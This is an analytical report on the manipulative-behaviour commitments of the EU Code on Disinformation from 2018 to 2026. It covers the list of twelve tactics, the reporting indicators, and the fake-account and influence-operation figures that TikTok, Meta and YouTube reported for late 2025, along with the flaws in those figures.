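# Manipulative behaviour under the EU Code on Disinformation: commitments, the list of tactics and platform reporting

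## 2018 to 2021: The first Code and its promises on fake accounts

The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation is a set of voluntary commitments that companies and organisations sign to limit the spread of disinformation in the European Union. It dates from 2018. Its signatories rewrote it in 2022, and in 2025 it became a Code of Conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. One chapter, "Integrity of Services", covers manipulative behaviour such as fake accounts, automated posting and impersonation.

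Other chapters cover advertising, fact-checking and the information that users see beside a post. The integrity chapter covers who is behind a message and how it spreads, whether or not the message is true. Fact-checkers would miss fake accounts that spread a true message to millions of people. A false message can also spread without any fake accounts, because people believe it and share it.

Free speech is another reason for platforms to look at behaviour. In the 2018 *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, the signatories agreed that they should not delete lawful messages "solely on the basis that they are thought to be 'false'". A rule against running fake accounts lets a platform act against them without deciding whether their posts are true.

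### The methods, and the meaning of "disinformation"

A fake account presents a person or organisation other than its real holder, such as a "nurse from Lyon" whom a marketing firm made up. A pseudonym alone does not make an account fake, and every version of the Code protects anonymous and pseudonymous use. A bot network is a group of accounts that software controls, such as four hundred profiles that repost one party's slogan within the same minute. Impersonation uses an existing identity, as when someone copies a newspaper's logo and layout to publish an interview that never took place.

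In a hack-and-leak operation, someone steals private material and releases it, sometimes altered, to influence the public. For example, a candidate's e-mails might appear online two days before a vote with one forgery among the genuine messages. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while misleading people or the platform about who they are or what they are doing. The accounts can be real, as when thirty employees of a company post under their own names in favour of its new quarry but pose as unconnected neighbours.

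The 2018 signatories used the European Commission's definition of disinformation, which covers "verifiably false or misleading information" that is created, presented and spread for economic gain or to deceive the public intentionally. The information must also be such that it may cause public harm, such as a threat to democratic politics, health, the environment or security. The definition excludes misleading advertising, reporting errors, satire, parody and clearly identified partisan news.

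This definition fits awkwardly with a chapter on behaviour, because it excludes a bot network that posts only accurate news. The introductory clauses of the 2018 text refer to accounts "whose purpose and intent is to spread Disinformation", but the commitments have no such limit. *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022) widens the definition to include misinformation (false content that people share without harmful intent), foreign interference and information influence operations. Information influence operations are coordinated efforts by domestic or foreign actors to influence an audience through "a range of deceptive means", so their inclusion extends the definition to deceptive methods as well as false content.

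### What platforms promised in 2018

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising bodies signed the Code in October 2018, according to the European Commission's *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022). Microsoft followed in May 2019 and TikTok in June 2020. Two of the fifteen substantive commitments concerned the integrity of services. Under Commitment 5, platforms promised to have "clear policies regarding identity and the misuse of automated bots" and to enforce them within the EU. Under Commitment 6, they promised to publish a policy on impermissible uses of automated systems where EU users could read it.

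The introductory clauses say that these promises aim to close fake accounts and to mark bots so that nobody mistakes them for people. They also let each platform decide which accounts exist to spread disinformation. The text does not define a fake account or a bot, and it sets no target or minimum level of enforcement. A company that published a bot policy and applied it only occasionally could fairly have said it had kept both commitments.

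Each signatory promised to publish an annual report assessing its own work. For integrity of services, the only suggested content was the "measures to integrate and roll-out policies". The signatories also promised to choose an objective outside organisation to review these reports. Any signatory could leave at any time, and the only sanction for breaking commitments was an invitation from the others to withdraw.

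The Commission convened the Sounding Board of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation Online, made up of media, civil society, fact-checking and academic representatives, to comment on the industry's draft. The board criticised the Code before anyone had signed it, in *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018). It found no meaningful commitments, measurable objectives or enforcement tool, and concluded that the platforms had not delivered a code of practice. In a meeting on the draft of 13 September 2018, the European Commission had suggested indicators that would measure the Code's effectiveness as well as its implementation. The final text has no such indicator for fake accounts or bots.

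Regular reporting began in January 2019, ahead of the European Parliament elections in May. Facebook, Google and Twitter sent monthly reports through May at the European Commission's request, partly on fake accounts and malicious bots. The first annual self-assessments followed in October. In its summary, *Annual self-assessment reports of signatories to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2019), the Commission judged work on integrity to be further along than work for users and researchers. It also observed that the metrics were "mainly output indicators rather than impact indicators". Counts of what the platforms had removed did not show how much difference the removals made.

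### What the Commission found in 2020

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (September 2020), a staff working document, is the fullest review of this first period. It credits the platforms with acting against manipulative accounts and gradually improving their disclosures about influence operations. It also collects the platforms' main figures.

| Company | What the company counted | Number | Period |
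|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Fake accounts disabled | 2.19 billion | January to March 2019 |
| Facebook | Accounts, pages and groups removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour | 7,606 | January to October 2019 |
| Google | YouTube channels removed under its policy on spam, misleading content and scams | Over 10.8 million | September 2018 to August 2019 |
| Google | YouTube channels removed for impersonation | Over 56,500 | September 2018 to August 2019 |
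| Twitter | Accounts "challenged" | 126 million | January to August 2019 |

These figures are of little use for comparison. Facebook's two figures differ by a factor of almost 300,000 because one covers fake accounts of every kind and the other only organised campaigns. Google's biggest figure includes ordinary scams, and Twitter counted challenges to accounts rather than removals. None of these counts shows how many manipulative accounts were still active. Facebook also stated that it had found 99.6% of the fake accounts it acted on in the second quarter of 2020 before any user reported them, but that percentage doesn't take into account the fake accounts it missed.

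Another problem was that platforms reported on manipulative behaviour in global totals, so the European Commission could not work out what their policies had achieved in the EU or in any one member state. It wanted to know who was behind manipulative campaigns, whom they targeted, how their messages spread and how many users had engaged with them. Thirteen national authorities in the European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services (ERGA) were ready to check the platforms' self-assessments against conditions in their own countries, but found very little country data in them (ERGA, 2020). In November 2019 ERGA and the Commission sent the platforms specific questions for each of the thirteen countries, but received generic answers. Only the Italian and German regulators monitored the integrity chapter.

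Terminology was another problem. The European Commission noted that "fake accounts", "fake engagement" and "malicious bots" lacked a uniform definition, and that "inauthentic behaviour" might be interchangeable with "inauthentic coordinated behaviour" or "online manipulation". This was arguably the most basic fault, because figures for each country would have helped little if Facebook and Twitter had counted different things.

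Commitment 5 was also too narrow. Because it mentioned only identity and bots, the platforms reported mostly on fake accounts, bots and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. They covered bought followers, likes and views "only very broadly, if at all". The Commission pointed to research on campaigns that used many other methods, which a platform could ignore without breaking its promises. These included hack-and-leak operations, account takeovers, fake parody accounts, paid influencers and deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, video or audio).

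The reports on coordinated behaviour dealt mainly with foreign actors, although researchers were finding a growing role for domestic ones. The European Commission cited, as an example, a study by Davis, Livingston and Hindman of suspicious accounts that promoted the party Alternative für Deutschland before the 2019 European elections. The party never polled above 15% in the months before the vote, yet it received 86% of all shares and 75% of all comments on German political Facebook. This gap is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove manipulation, since a party with unusually keen supporters could also collect far more shares than its vote would suggest. Only Facebook had the account data that could settle the question.

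To measure progress, the Commission proposed two kinds of indicator. Service-level indicators would show the results of each platform's own policies. Structural indicators would show the prevalence of disinformation, meaning its share of what people see rather than the number of items a platform takes down. The consultancy Valdani, Vicari and Associates had worked out a method for structural indicators in the European Commission's *Study for the assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice* (2020). It involved recruiting a representative panel in each member state and, with the members' consent, recording which news sources they reached. This would capture exposure to unreliable websites well enough, but it would be less useful for detecting fake accounts, which a panel member may scroll past without knowing.

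The outside review never took place. ERGA called the failure to appoint a reviewer a breach of the Code. The European Commission wrote in one passage that the signatories had been "unable to engage an appropriate" organisation and in another that they were in breach. Without the review, the public had only the companies' own accounts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, had tracked disinformation during the 2019 campaign. Its evaluation, *Cracking the Code* (Colliver, 2020), concluded that the Code had prompted real progress, most of all on political advertising, but that self-regulation without any penalty for non-compliance had undermined it.

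### What the Commission asked for in 2021

From 2020 the platforms sent the Commission monthly reports on their work against COVID-19 disinformation. Like their earlier reports, these were uneven in detail, gave too little data by country and followed no common template. In May 2021 the European Commission (2021) published its Guidance on how the signatories should strengthen the Code.

Its central request on manipulative behaviour was a shared list of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the methods used to run a manipulation campaign rather than the content of its messages. The signatories were to define each method precisely enough to compare its prevalence across platforms. *The Code* (2025) has a counterpart to each of the main requests. Its commitments date from 2022, apart from technical changes.

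| Request in the 2021 Guidance | Where it went |
|---|---|
| A common understanding of banned manipulative behaviour, with a list of TTPs | Commitment 14 (Measure 14.3) |
| Policies against the full range of methods, including hack-and-leak operations, impersonation, deepfakes and bought engagement | Commitment 14 (Measures 14.1 and 14.2) |
| Figures on the impact of manipulative behaviour, broken down by member state | Commitment 14 (indicators under Measure 14.2) |
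| Attention to the AI Act's transparency duties and its list of prohibited manipulative practices | Commitment 15 |
| Channels between platforms' security teams, so that a campaign removed from one service does not resurface on another | Commitment 16 |
| A way to revise the commitments as tactics change | Yearly updates of the TTP list, and a permanent Task-force of signatories and EU bodies under the Commission's chairmanship |
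| An internal complaints system for users affected by enforcement | A section on appeals in the chapter on users |

The later text weakened some requests. The European Commission wanted the commitments themselves to set benchmarks for platforms' countermeasures, but under the later text, signatories "will aim to develop" them. Platforms have to provide prevalence estimates only for TTPs where they can compute one.

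Even so, this is far more than the platforms had accepted in 2018, and the DSA helps to explain why they agreed to it. The Commission had already proposed that law when the Guidance came out. The proposal would require very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including intentional manipulation. They would therefore have to act against fake accounts and bot networks whether or not they signed a code.

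Joining the Code remained voluntary, as the European Commission stressed in its questions and answers on the Guidance, but it gave these companies an early chance to design measures that the law would soon require. *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* states in its preamble that signing up to all relevant commitments should count as "a possible risk mitigation measure". Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, warned that very large platforms that repeatedly broke the Code and failed to mitigate their risks properly could face fines of up to 6% of global turnover.

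## 2022: Three commitments and a list of twelve tactics

When the signatories rewrote the Code in June 2022, they replaced the two integrity promises of 2018 with three longer commitments. Under Commitment 14, they agree on which manipulative behaviour to ban, and they report on how they enforce the ban. Commitment 15 covers AI systems and manipulated media, and Commitment 16 covers the exchange of information between platforms. Each commitment consists of measures, on which the signatories report in two ways. A Qualitative Reporting Element (QRE) is a question that a signatory answers in words. A Service Level Indicator (SLI) is a figure that a signatory gives for each member state where possible. The integrity chapter has eight QREs and five SLIs.

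The signatories amended the text in October 2024, before it became a Code of Conduct. This chapter is almost identical in *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* and the European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025). The newer text cites the AI Act as a law instead of a proposal, names fewer kinds of actor in one measure on sharing information, and words the SLIs as full sentences. A more important change, in the preamble, lets signatories drop individual commitments that "cease to be relevant, pertinent and practicable" for their services, after discussing the change with the Task-force and giving their reasons. The 2022 text mentioned only adding commitments or leaving the Code altogether.

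### Commitment 14: Rules, reports and a shared list

Under Measure 14.1, platforms adopt clear policies against manipulative behaviour, based on the latest evidence of how campaigns work. They list these policies in their reports, match them to the threats in the commitment (QRE 14.1.1) and describe how they proactively look for violations (QRE 14.1.2). TikTok's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for July to December 2025, for example, explains how the company's investigators recognise a covert influence operation. They look for accounts that coordinate, mislead users or TikTok's systems, and try to manipulate public debate. People who openly campaign together for a cause do not break TikTok's policy.

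Measure 14.2 covers enforcement. Platforms keep a public list of their policies and report the actions they have taken under them, broken down by tactic and country. Four of the chapter's five SLIs fall under this measure. Under Measure 14.3, the signatories agree in the Task-force on the list of TTPs, publish it and update it every year.

Commitment 14 opens with a promise of policies against "both misinformation and disinformation", which allows rules about content in a chapter on behaviour. TikTok lists its bans on dangerous health claims and climate change denial under hack-and-leak operations, although they have little obvious connection to such operations.

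The Code protects anonymous and pseudonymous accounts in one of the chapter's introductory clauses, where the signatories cite the rights to privacy and data protection. Requiring everyone to post under a legal name would go against this clause, so platforms have to look for deception instead. TikTok bans an invented persona only where it finds a "demonstrated intent to mislead", and it allows parody and fan accounts that are labelled as such. But the Code has no measure to implement the clause, and platforms don't have to report how many harmless pseudonymous accounts they close by mistake.

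### The twelve tactics

Commitment 14 names eight behaviours. In June 2022, subgroups of the Task-force began several tasks, including drawing up a longer common list of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), according to the European Commission's *Signatories of the Code of Practice on Disinformation deliver their first baseline* (2023). The subgroups agreed on twelve items, which are part of the template that signatories fill in. DOT Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for 2024 is a nearly blank copy of this template, because DOT Europe is a trade association with no platform of its own.

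Items 1 to 5 cover creating accounts and other assets and making them seem credible. Items 6 to 12 cover spreading content, including attempts to target particular people or silence opponents.

| Item | Group | Tactic in plain words | Closest behaviour in Commitment 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assets | Creating fake accounts or bot networks, whether software or people run them | Fake accounts |
| 2 | Assets | Using fake reactions, such as likes, upvotes and comments | Buying fake engagement |
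| 3 | Assets | Using fake followers or subscribers | Buying fake engagement |
| 4 | Assets | Setting up fake pages, groups, chat groups, forums or web domains | None |
| 5 | Assets | Hijacking an account or impersonating someone | Account takeovers; impersonation |
| 6 | Spread | Deliberately targeting vulnerable people, for example through personalised advertising or a faked location | None |
| 7 | Spread | Using deceptively manipulated media, from deepfakes to crude edits | Malicious deepfakes |
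| 8 | Spread | Hacking and leaking material, with or without alterations | Hack-and-leak operations |
| 9 | Spread | Deceptively coordinating the creation or amplification of content, including to manipulate algorithms | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour; bot-driven and other artificial amplification |
| 10 | Spread | Manipulating algorithms by deceptive means, for example through hashtags, data voids or echo chambers | Artificial amplification |
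| 11 | Spread | Paying for messages or influencer promotion without disclosing it | Undisclosed paid messages |
| 12 | Spread | Organising mass complaints about opponents' posts or accounts that break no rule | None |

A data void is a search term with few reliable results, which a campaign can fill with its own material.

The Task-force split "the purchase of fake engagements" into reactions and followers. It also changed the tactic from buying them to using them, so likes from a campaign's own bots are now covered. "Malicious deep fakes" became deceptive manipulated media, which includes a genuine clip slowed down to make a politician sound drunk. Fake pages and domains, the targeting of vulnerable people and mass reporting have no direct counterpart among the eight behaviours.

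Coordinated inauthentic behaviour no longer has its own item. The fake accounts belong under item 1, their pages under item 4 and their joint posting under item 9. This is awkward for platforms, because their investigators uncover whole networks, which rarely fit under one item.

### The debt to AMITT

Such a list is modelled on those used in cybersecurity, where analysts catalogue attackers' methods so that companies can understand each other's warnings. AMITT (Adversarial Misinformation and Influence Tactics and Techniques) applied this approach to disinformation. Commitment 14 and Measure 14.1 both cite AMITT as an example of the evidence platforms should use.

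AMITT has since become DISARM. The DISARM Foundation, the British organisation that maintains it, joined the Code in July 2025 and took on Commitments 14 and 16. The foundation offers DISARM as a standard vocabulary for sharing information and a checklist of behaviours common in influence operations. Some of the Code's items are close to DISARM entries. DISARM includes exploiting data voids, for example, and its entry on reporting "non-violative opposing content" has almost the same wording as item 12. But DISARM is far more detailed, with well over a hundred techniques.

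It also divides an operation into four phases: planning, preparation, execution and assessment. The Code's two groups correspond roughly to preparation and execution. Leaving out planning and assessment is reasonable, since platforms seldom see organisers plan a campaign or review its results.

The Code's list has no item for concealment, which is harder to defend. DISARM has a category for how operators hide their activity and keep it going. When TikTok introduced a policy in late 2025 against methods of evading moderation, it reported the policy under item 9, on coordination.

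### Where the items overlap

Suppose a public relations firm wants voters to reject a new tram line in a local referendum. It creates 300 fake accounts posing as residents (item 1) and a page called "Neighbours Against the Tram" (item 4), then buys 20,000 followers for the page (item 3). It circulates a fake recording of the mayor's voice (item 7). It pays a popular local cook to attack the project without disclosing the payment (item 11). It also uses the 300 accounts to file complaints against the pro-tram campaign until the platform suspends the campaign's page (item 12).

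The list works less well when, on the Sunday before the vote, all 300 accounts post the same hashtag within ten minutes so that the platform's algorithm will show it as trending. This is both coordinated posting that misleads people about the popularity of a message (item 9) and the deceptive use of a hashtag to manipulate an algorithm (item 10). Reserving item 9 for coordination and item 10 for tricks that a single account can also play would not separate the two, because the full wording of item 9 expressly includes attempts to manipulate algorithms. If the accounts also like one another's posts, item 2 applies too.

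Real reports have the same problem. The technology company Logically's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for June to December 2022 describes a campaign in which nine Twitter accounts shared almost identical posts, and lists it under item 10, although item 9 fits at least as well. TikTok has no separate data for items 9, 10 and 12 and refers readers to the networks it lists under item 6, on vulnerable people. One of these networks, in Hungary, liked and reposted its own content in favour of the Fidesz party. Items 2 and 9 describe that behaviour much better.

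The template permits some of this. Signatories should report on each tactic separately, but may cover several in one table if they explain why. Two companies' figures for item 9 may therefore measure different things, even though both use the same list.

### A yearly update that does not appear to have happened

The signatories had to agree on the list within six months of signing and promised to update it at least once a year, so three updates should have followed by the end of 2025. But the same twelve items appear in Logically's first report, due on 31 January 2023, in DOT Europe's report for 2024 and in TikTok's report for the second half of 2025. Only the spelling of "personalised" differs. TikTok's report is part of the round that the European Commission announced in March 2026, the first since the Code took effect as a Code of Conduct.

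Signatories use QRE 14.3.1 to report updates to the list and any common objectives and benchmarks. In its answer, TikTok mentions its help with the "first list" and its own publications on new tactics, but does not mention a revision of the list or any benchmarks.

The signatories promised to update the list, and the gap on evading moderation gave them a reason to do so. They may have reviewed it each year and decided to keep it unchanged. The European Commission describes their duty as a periodic review, and a stable list makes it easier to compare years. But other parts of the template are out of date too. TikTok's copy for late 2025 still calls the AI Act a "proposal".

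### What the four indicators measure

The template has a table for each tactic, with twelve columns for SLIs 14.2.1 to 14.2.4. A large platform that filled in every column for every tactic and all 27 member states would make 3,888 entries per service every six months. The suggested limit for explaining how the platform arrived at the data in a table is 500 characters, or about five lines.

Under SLI 14.2.1, a platform reports how many instances of a tactic it identified and how many actions it took, by type. The template does not define "instance". The 300 accounts in the tram campaign could count as one instance or 300, and their removal as one action or 300.

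SLI 14.2.2 covers views and engagement (such as likes, shares and comments) before and after the platform acted. Suppose that the tram campaign's posts had 400,000 views before the platform labelled them as misleading and 10,000 afterwards. The first figure shows how widely the posts had spread, and the second gives some idea of whether the label worked, although most posts lose their audience within days anyway. Removed posts get no further views, so the second figure is useful only for milder measures.

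SLI 14.2.3 concerns the effect on genuine users: how far fake accounts reach them, which audiences a campaign targets and which narratives it uses. It comes closest to the figures on impact that the European Commission requested in its 2021 Guidance, but signatories have to report these metrics only "once available". They promised under Measure 14.2 to develop the metrics, but without a deadline. Views are a poor substitute because some of the 400,000 may come from other fake accounts, and a real person may scroll past a post without taking it in.

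SLI 14.2.4 measures prevalence, the share of all content, views and engagement on the service that involves a given tactic. Signatories have to estimate it only for tactics "where such prevalence estimate is possible to compute". If the service had two billion views in the same period, the tram campaign's 400,000 would make up 0.02%. This figure leaves out every campaign that the platform missed. To estimate the true share, the platform would have to check a random sample of posts or accounts, but the Code does not prescribe a method.

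SLIs 14.2.1 and 14.2.2 have no such conditions. Even so, a signatory without the data can leave a table empty if it explains why and says how it plans to fill the gap.

### Commitment 15: AI systems and manipulated media

Commitment 15 applies to signatories that develop or operate AI systems and also carry AI-generated or manipulated content. They promise to "take into consideration" the AI Act's transparency duties and its list of prohibited manipulative practices. In 2022 they were preparing for a law that had not yet been adopted. Now that the Act is in force, the commitment is weaker than the legal duties.

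The main transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The Act requires clear labels on deepfakes, and on published text about matters of public interest if an AI system wrote or altered it. It also requires companies to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The notice's title refers to a separate voluntary code, which gives practical steps for companies that provide or use generative AI.

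A platform that only hosts someone else's deepfake is generally neither the provider nor the user of the AI system that made it, so Measure 15.1 is still useful. It commits signatories to policies against prohibited manipulative practices by AI systems that generate or alter content, for example by warning users and proactively detecting such content. TikTok requires users to disclose realistic AI-generated scenes. It can also label an upload automatically if the file carries Content Credentials, metadata that identify AI-generated material.

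Under Measure 15.2, signatories promise that their algorithms for detecting and punishing banned conduct are trustworthy, respect users' rights and do not themselves manipulate people. Both measures require only written answers. Signatories report figures on deepfakes under item 7 of the list, and they do not have to report how often their detection algorithms make mistakes.

### Commitment 16: Sharing information between platforms

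Under Measure 16.1, signatories share information about cross-platform influence operations, foreign interference and other incidents, in a subgroup of the Task-force or in existing forums. They name the forums they use and report what they have learned. For SLI 16.1.1, they count the actions they took as a result and name the affected member states, if known.

Such a count is hard to interpret. A company that removes an account after a tip from another may already have been investigating it, so the removal may not be a result of sharing. Signatories also have to comply with privacy law and consider the risks to human rights. This limits what they can share, because phone numbers and internet addresses, which could help link accounts across services, are often personal data.

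Under Measure 16.2, signatories give qualitative examples of known actors moving between platforms to escape moderation, reach new audiences or coordinate where scrutiny is lighter. Logically described a network that spread a Pakistan-based terrorist group's propaganda in India through three Telegram channels, two Facebook pages and three YouTube channels. Its investigators linked the channels and pages by their shared branding, type of content and descriptions when the network had at most a few hundred subscribers.

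In 2022 this measure covered known actors of "misinformation, disinformation and information manipulation", but the amended text mentions only disinformation. Dropping misinformation makes sense, because people who share falsehoods in good faith don't need to be tracked across platforms. It is less clear why the signatories dropped information manipulation, which would include a network of fake accounts that spreads true stories. The change may make little difference, since the preamble still defines disinformation broadly enough to include influence operations.

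## 2023 to 2026: What platforms report and what the figures count

Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published their first reports under the 2022 Code in early 2023, on the Code's Transparency Centre website. The European Commission found Twitter's report "short of data". Twitter, now X, left the Code in May 2023 and no longer reports under it. When the Commission announced a new round of reports in March 2025, the major platforms it named were Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok.

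Very large platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year. The latest round the European Commission has announced came out on 24 March 2026 and covers July to December 2025. Reports for January to June 2026 do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. Published reports can also change. In June 2026, Meta added information on all three integrity commitments, so its current report differs from the one the Commission announced in March.

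### TikTok's 26 million accounts and its 560

TikTok's report for late 2025 has country figures for five of the twelve tactics. These are its totals for the EU:

| What TikTok counted | Removed or banned | Prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 26,278,083 | No figure |
| Fake likes | 2,001,346,591 | 1,292,430,673 |
| Fake followers | 1,340,599,145 | 1,025,880,933 |
| Accounts that broke the impersonation policy | 49,094 | No figure |
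| Videos that broke the policy on edited and AI-generated media | 170,680 | No figure |

TikTok also lists six covert influence operations, with 560 accounts in total. It therefore removed almost 47,000 fake accounts for every account in these operations.

The two counts differ so much because TikTok produces them in different ways. Automated systems stop or remove fake accounts when they detect suspicious patterns, without needing to establish who runs an account or why. Investigators of influence operations have to prove coordinated deception. TikTok calls these investigations "resource-intensive" and removes accounts only when its investigators are highly confident.

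The list of tactics describes item 1 as creating fake accounts for a disinformation campaign, but TikTok's 26 million include fake accounts of every kind. An account used to sell followers counts the same as one that poses as a Polish journalist. The 26 million figure mostly measures how much crude abuse TikTok's filters catch. The smaller figure is a minimum because it covers only operations that investigators found and could prove.

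One of the six networks operated from Belarus and had 50,498 followers when TikTok removed it. Its 15 accounts criticised Polish and Latvian immigration policies, and some posed as local media or independent journalists. Another network operated from Poland and had 35,929 followers when TikTok removed it. Its 14 accounts used AI-generated personas to call for Poland to leave the EU.

The 560 accounts had about a million followers, or roughly 1,800 each, whereas the 26 million fake accounts averaged just over three. Some of the followers may be fake too, but the difference is large enough to show that the number of accounts is a poor guide to a campaign's reach.

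A single network in Thailand accounts for 398 of the 560 accounts and 709,570 of the followers. TikTok's list is supposed to cover networks that targeted a European market or operated from an EU country, but TikTok describes this one as targeting "a Chinese-speaking audience" and does not explain its connection to Europe. Without this network, the total is 162 accounts.

### What the 2.46% measures

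TikTok gives a figure of 2.46% for fake accounts under SLI 14.2.4, the indicator for prevalence. It describes this as the monthly average of fake accounts divided by monthly active users, of whom it has 178 million in the EU. The calculation is easy to rebuild:

- 26,278,083 removed accounts ÷ 6 months = about 4,379,681 a month
- 4,379,681 ÷ 178,000,000 monthly users = 2.46%

The ratio compares the number of fake accounts TikTok removed with its number of users, so it does not mean that about one TikTok account in forty is fake. It leaves out the fake accounts still on the service. Suppose a platform has 100 million users, 10 million of them fake. If it removes none of the fake accounts, its ratio is 0%. If it removes all of them in one month, its ratio for that month is 10%, although none are left.

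The result also depends on using a month as the unit. The same removals and number of users would give less than 0.6% as a weekly average and 14.8% as a six-month total. A real estimate of the share of fake accounts on a given day would not change with the unit. Some of the removed accounts may also never have been among the 178 million, since TikTok removes many accounts for spam-like behaviour, possibly soon after they register.

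TikTok accurately describes its figure as a ratio. The ratio can show whether removals are growing faster than the user base, but not whether a rise comes from more fake accounts or from better detection.

Meta's report for the same period comes closer to meeting the indicator. Meta estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's worldwide daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. These figures cover fake accounts still in use, but only on Facebook and only worldwide. Meta separately reports acting on 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. In one passage it confuses the two measures and describes the 1.1 billion as "representing approximately 5%" of daily active people, which would mean Facebook had 22 billion daily users.

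YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026) gives a third kind of percentage. Channels removed under item 1 made up 27.67% of "all related channel removals" in the EU. This is a share of what YouTube took down, so it doesn't measure how much of the service is manipulative. Comparing it with the other two companies' figures would be meaningless, even though it is more than ten times TikTok's.

### Which country a fake account belongs to

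TikTok assigns 102,299 fake accounts to Liechtenstein, a country of about 40,000 people that is in the European Economic Area but not the EU. It assigns 109,658 to Hungary, which has more than nine million people. Finland and Slovakia each have over 2.1 million fake accounts, more than three times as many as Poland.

The reason is probably that TikTok assigns each fake account to the country where it was last active. If TikTok works this out from internet addresses, an operator in Asia who rents a server in Liechtenstein will appear as a Liechtenstein user. TikTok does not comment on the figures. YouTube's figures have a similar oddity. Of the 335,754 channels it removed in the EU under item 1, it places 76,212 in Cyprus, more than in Germany.

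TikTok's other figures follow different rules, so even a single country's row does not describe one group of accounts:

| Figure | How TikTok chooses the country |
|---|---|
| Fake accounts and their followers | Where the fake account was last active |
| Fake likes and fake followers | Where the user registered |
| Impersonation | The user's approximate location |
| Removed AI-generated or edited videos | Where someone posted the video |
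| Views of those videos | The viewer's approximate location |
| Influence operations | Where the network operated and whom it targeted |

The European Commission and national regulators had asked for country figures mainly to learn how manipulation affected each country. For that purpose, the location of a fake account's audience matters more than the location of the account. Platforms could also fairly argue that no rule will place fake accounts correctly, because the people who run them often hide their location. The fake accounts that TikTok places in France had almost ten followers each on average, while those it places in Finland had one follower for every seven accounts. These figures don't include where the followers live.

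TikTok does report where people watched the videos it removed under its policy on AI-generated and edited media. These videos had 513 million views in the EU, the best figure in TikTok's chapter for how many times people saw prohibited material. The policy also covers matters unrelated to disinformation campaigns, such as using a private person's likeness without permission. The country figures look doubtful here too. TikTok reports 8,952,387 views in Lithuania and 2,530 in neighbouring Latvia. One popular video in Lithuanian might explain part of the difference, but only 2,530 views in a whole country over six months suggests a fault in the data.

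Meta's report has a clearer error in the chapter on advertising. Meta gives the number of ads it removed under its policies on health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour and election interference, and then the number it removed for any reason. The second number should be at least as large as the first, but Meta gives "over 2,700" and "over 700" for Estonia, and "over 23,000" and "over 21,000" for Germany. Some of the figures are probably in the wrong rows. Meta's update in June 2026 did not correct the error.

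### TikTok's missing figures

TikTok fills in only part of the template. In some places it explains why, as the Code requires, and in others it does not.

| Missing figure | TikTok's stated reason |
|---|---|
| Item 4: fake pages, groups and domains | TikTok has no such features |
| Item 8: hack-and-leak operations | No "meaningful metrics" under its policy for this period; it refers to items 6 and 7 |
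| Items 9, 10 and 12: coordination, manipulation of algorithms and mass reporting | It refers to the influence operations under item 6 |
| Item 11: undisclosed paid promotion | "Insufficient data" for this period |
| Views and engagement after action against influence operations | "Not measured", without a reason |
| Actions resulting from shared information (SLI 16.1.1) | "N/A", without a reason |

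The missing figures for views after action matter least, since removed posts gain no more views and Meta enters zero in the same columns. Figures for views before removal would be more useful. TikTok instead gives follower numbers, which leave out everyone who saw a video because the algorithm recommended it.

Referring to item 6 makes sense for coordination, since all six operations were coordinated. It is much less convincing for mass reporting, because none of TikTok's six descriptions mentions accounts that filed false complaints against opponents. None mentions hacked material either. Readers cannot tell whether TikTok looked for these tactics and found nothing, or has no way of counting them.

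TikTok's explanation for not giving figures on undisclosed promotion is also weak. It lets people report suspected cases, and it removes undisclosed political content when it is highly confident that someone paid for it. It could presumably count those reports and removals, even if many paid posts go undetected.

### How the other services compare

YouTube and Google Search report separately, although Google owns both. Google's *Report March 2026* (2026) covers the search engine. The table compares both services' reports on Commitment 14 with those of TikTok and Meta.

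| Service | Main units | Geographic detail | Influence operations described | Items without figures of their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Accounts, likes, followers and videos | Member states; operations by origin and target | Six, identified by country | 4, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Accounts, pages and groups | Worldwide for fake accounts; operations by origin | Two removed, from Poland and Belarus; new findings on an Iranian one, "Endless Mayfly" | 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12 |
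| YouTube | Channels and videos | Member states | None; it refers to Google's quarterly bulletins | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 12 |
| Google Search | Enforcement actions and web domains | Worldwide only | None; it refers to the same bulletins | All; one set of totals covers 6, 9, 10 and 12 |

None of the four services gives a figure for hack-and-leak operations or undisclosed paid promotion. Meta does describe in words how the Belarusian network spread material from a hack-and-leak campaign, impersonated a Polish political party and spent about $1,800 on ads. But Meta doesn't include hack-and-leak among the tactics in its table for that network, so anyone who compiled only the figures would miss the case.

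YouTube says its figures have gaps because the shared list of tactics does not match its own rules. A single tactic can break several rules, some of which cover much more than that tactic. YouTube therefore gives figures only for the four items it can match best, and warns that even these may be too high. The problem is a reasonable one to raise, since platforms enforce their own policies every day and need extra work to sort the results again under the Code's twelve items. But it also means that the shared list has not produced common figures, which was its purpose.

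For the tactics it does cover, YouTube gives more useful detail on views than TikTok, because it sorts removed videos by how many views they had received. Of the 451 videos it removed in the EU for inauthentic coordination, 106 had more than 10,000 views. Of the 779 it removed as deceptive manipulated media, only 50 had that many, and 107 had none. The breakdown shows how often YouTube removed videos before many people had watched them, though only for the videos it caught.

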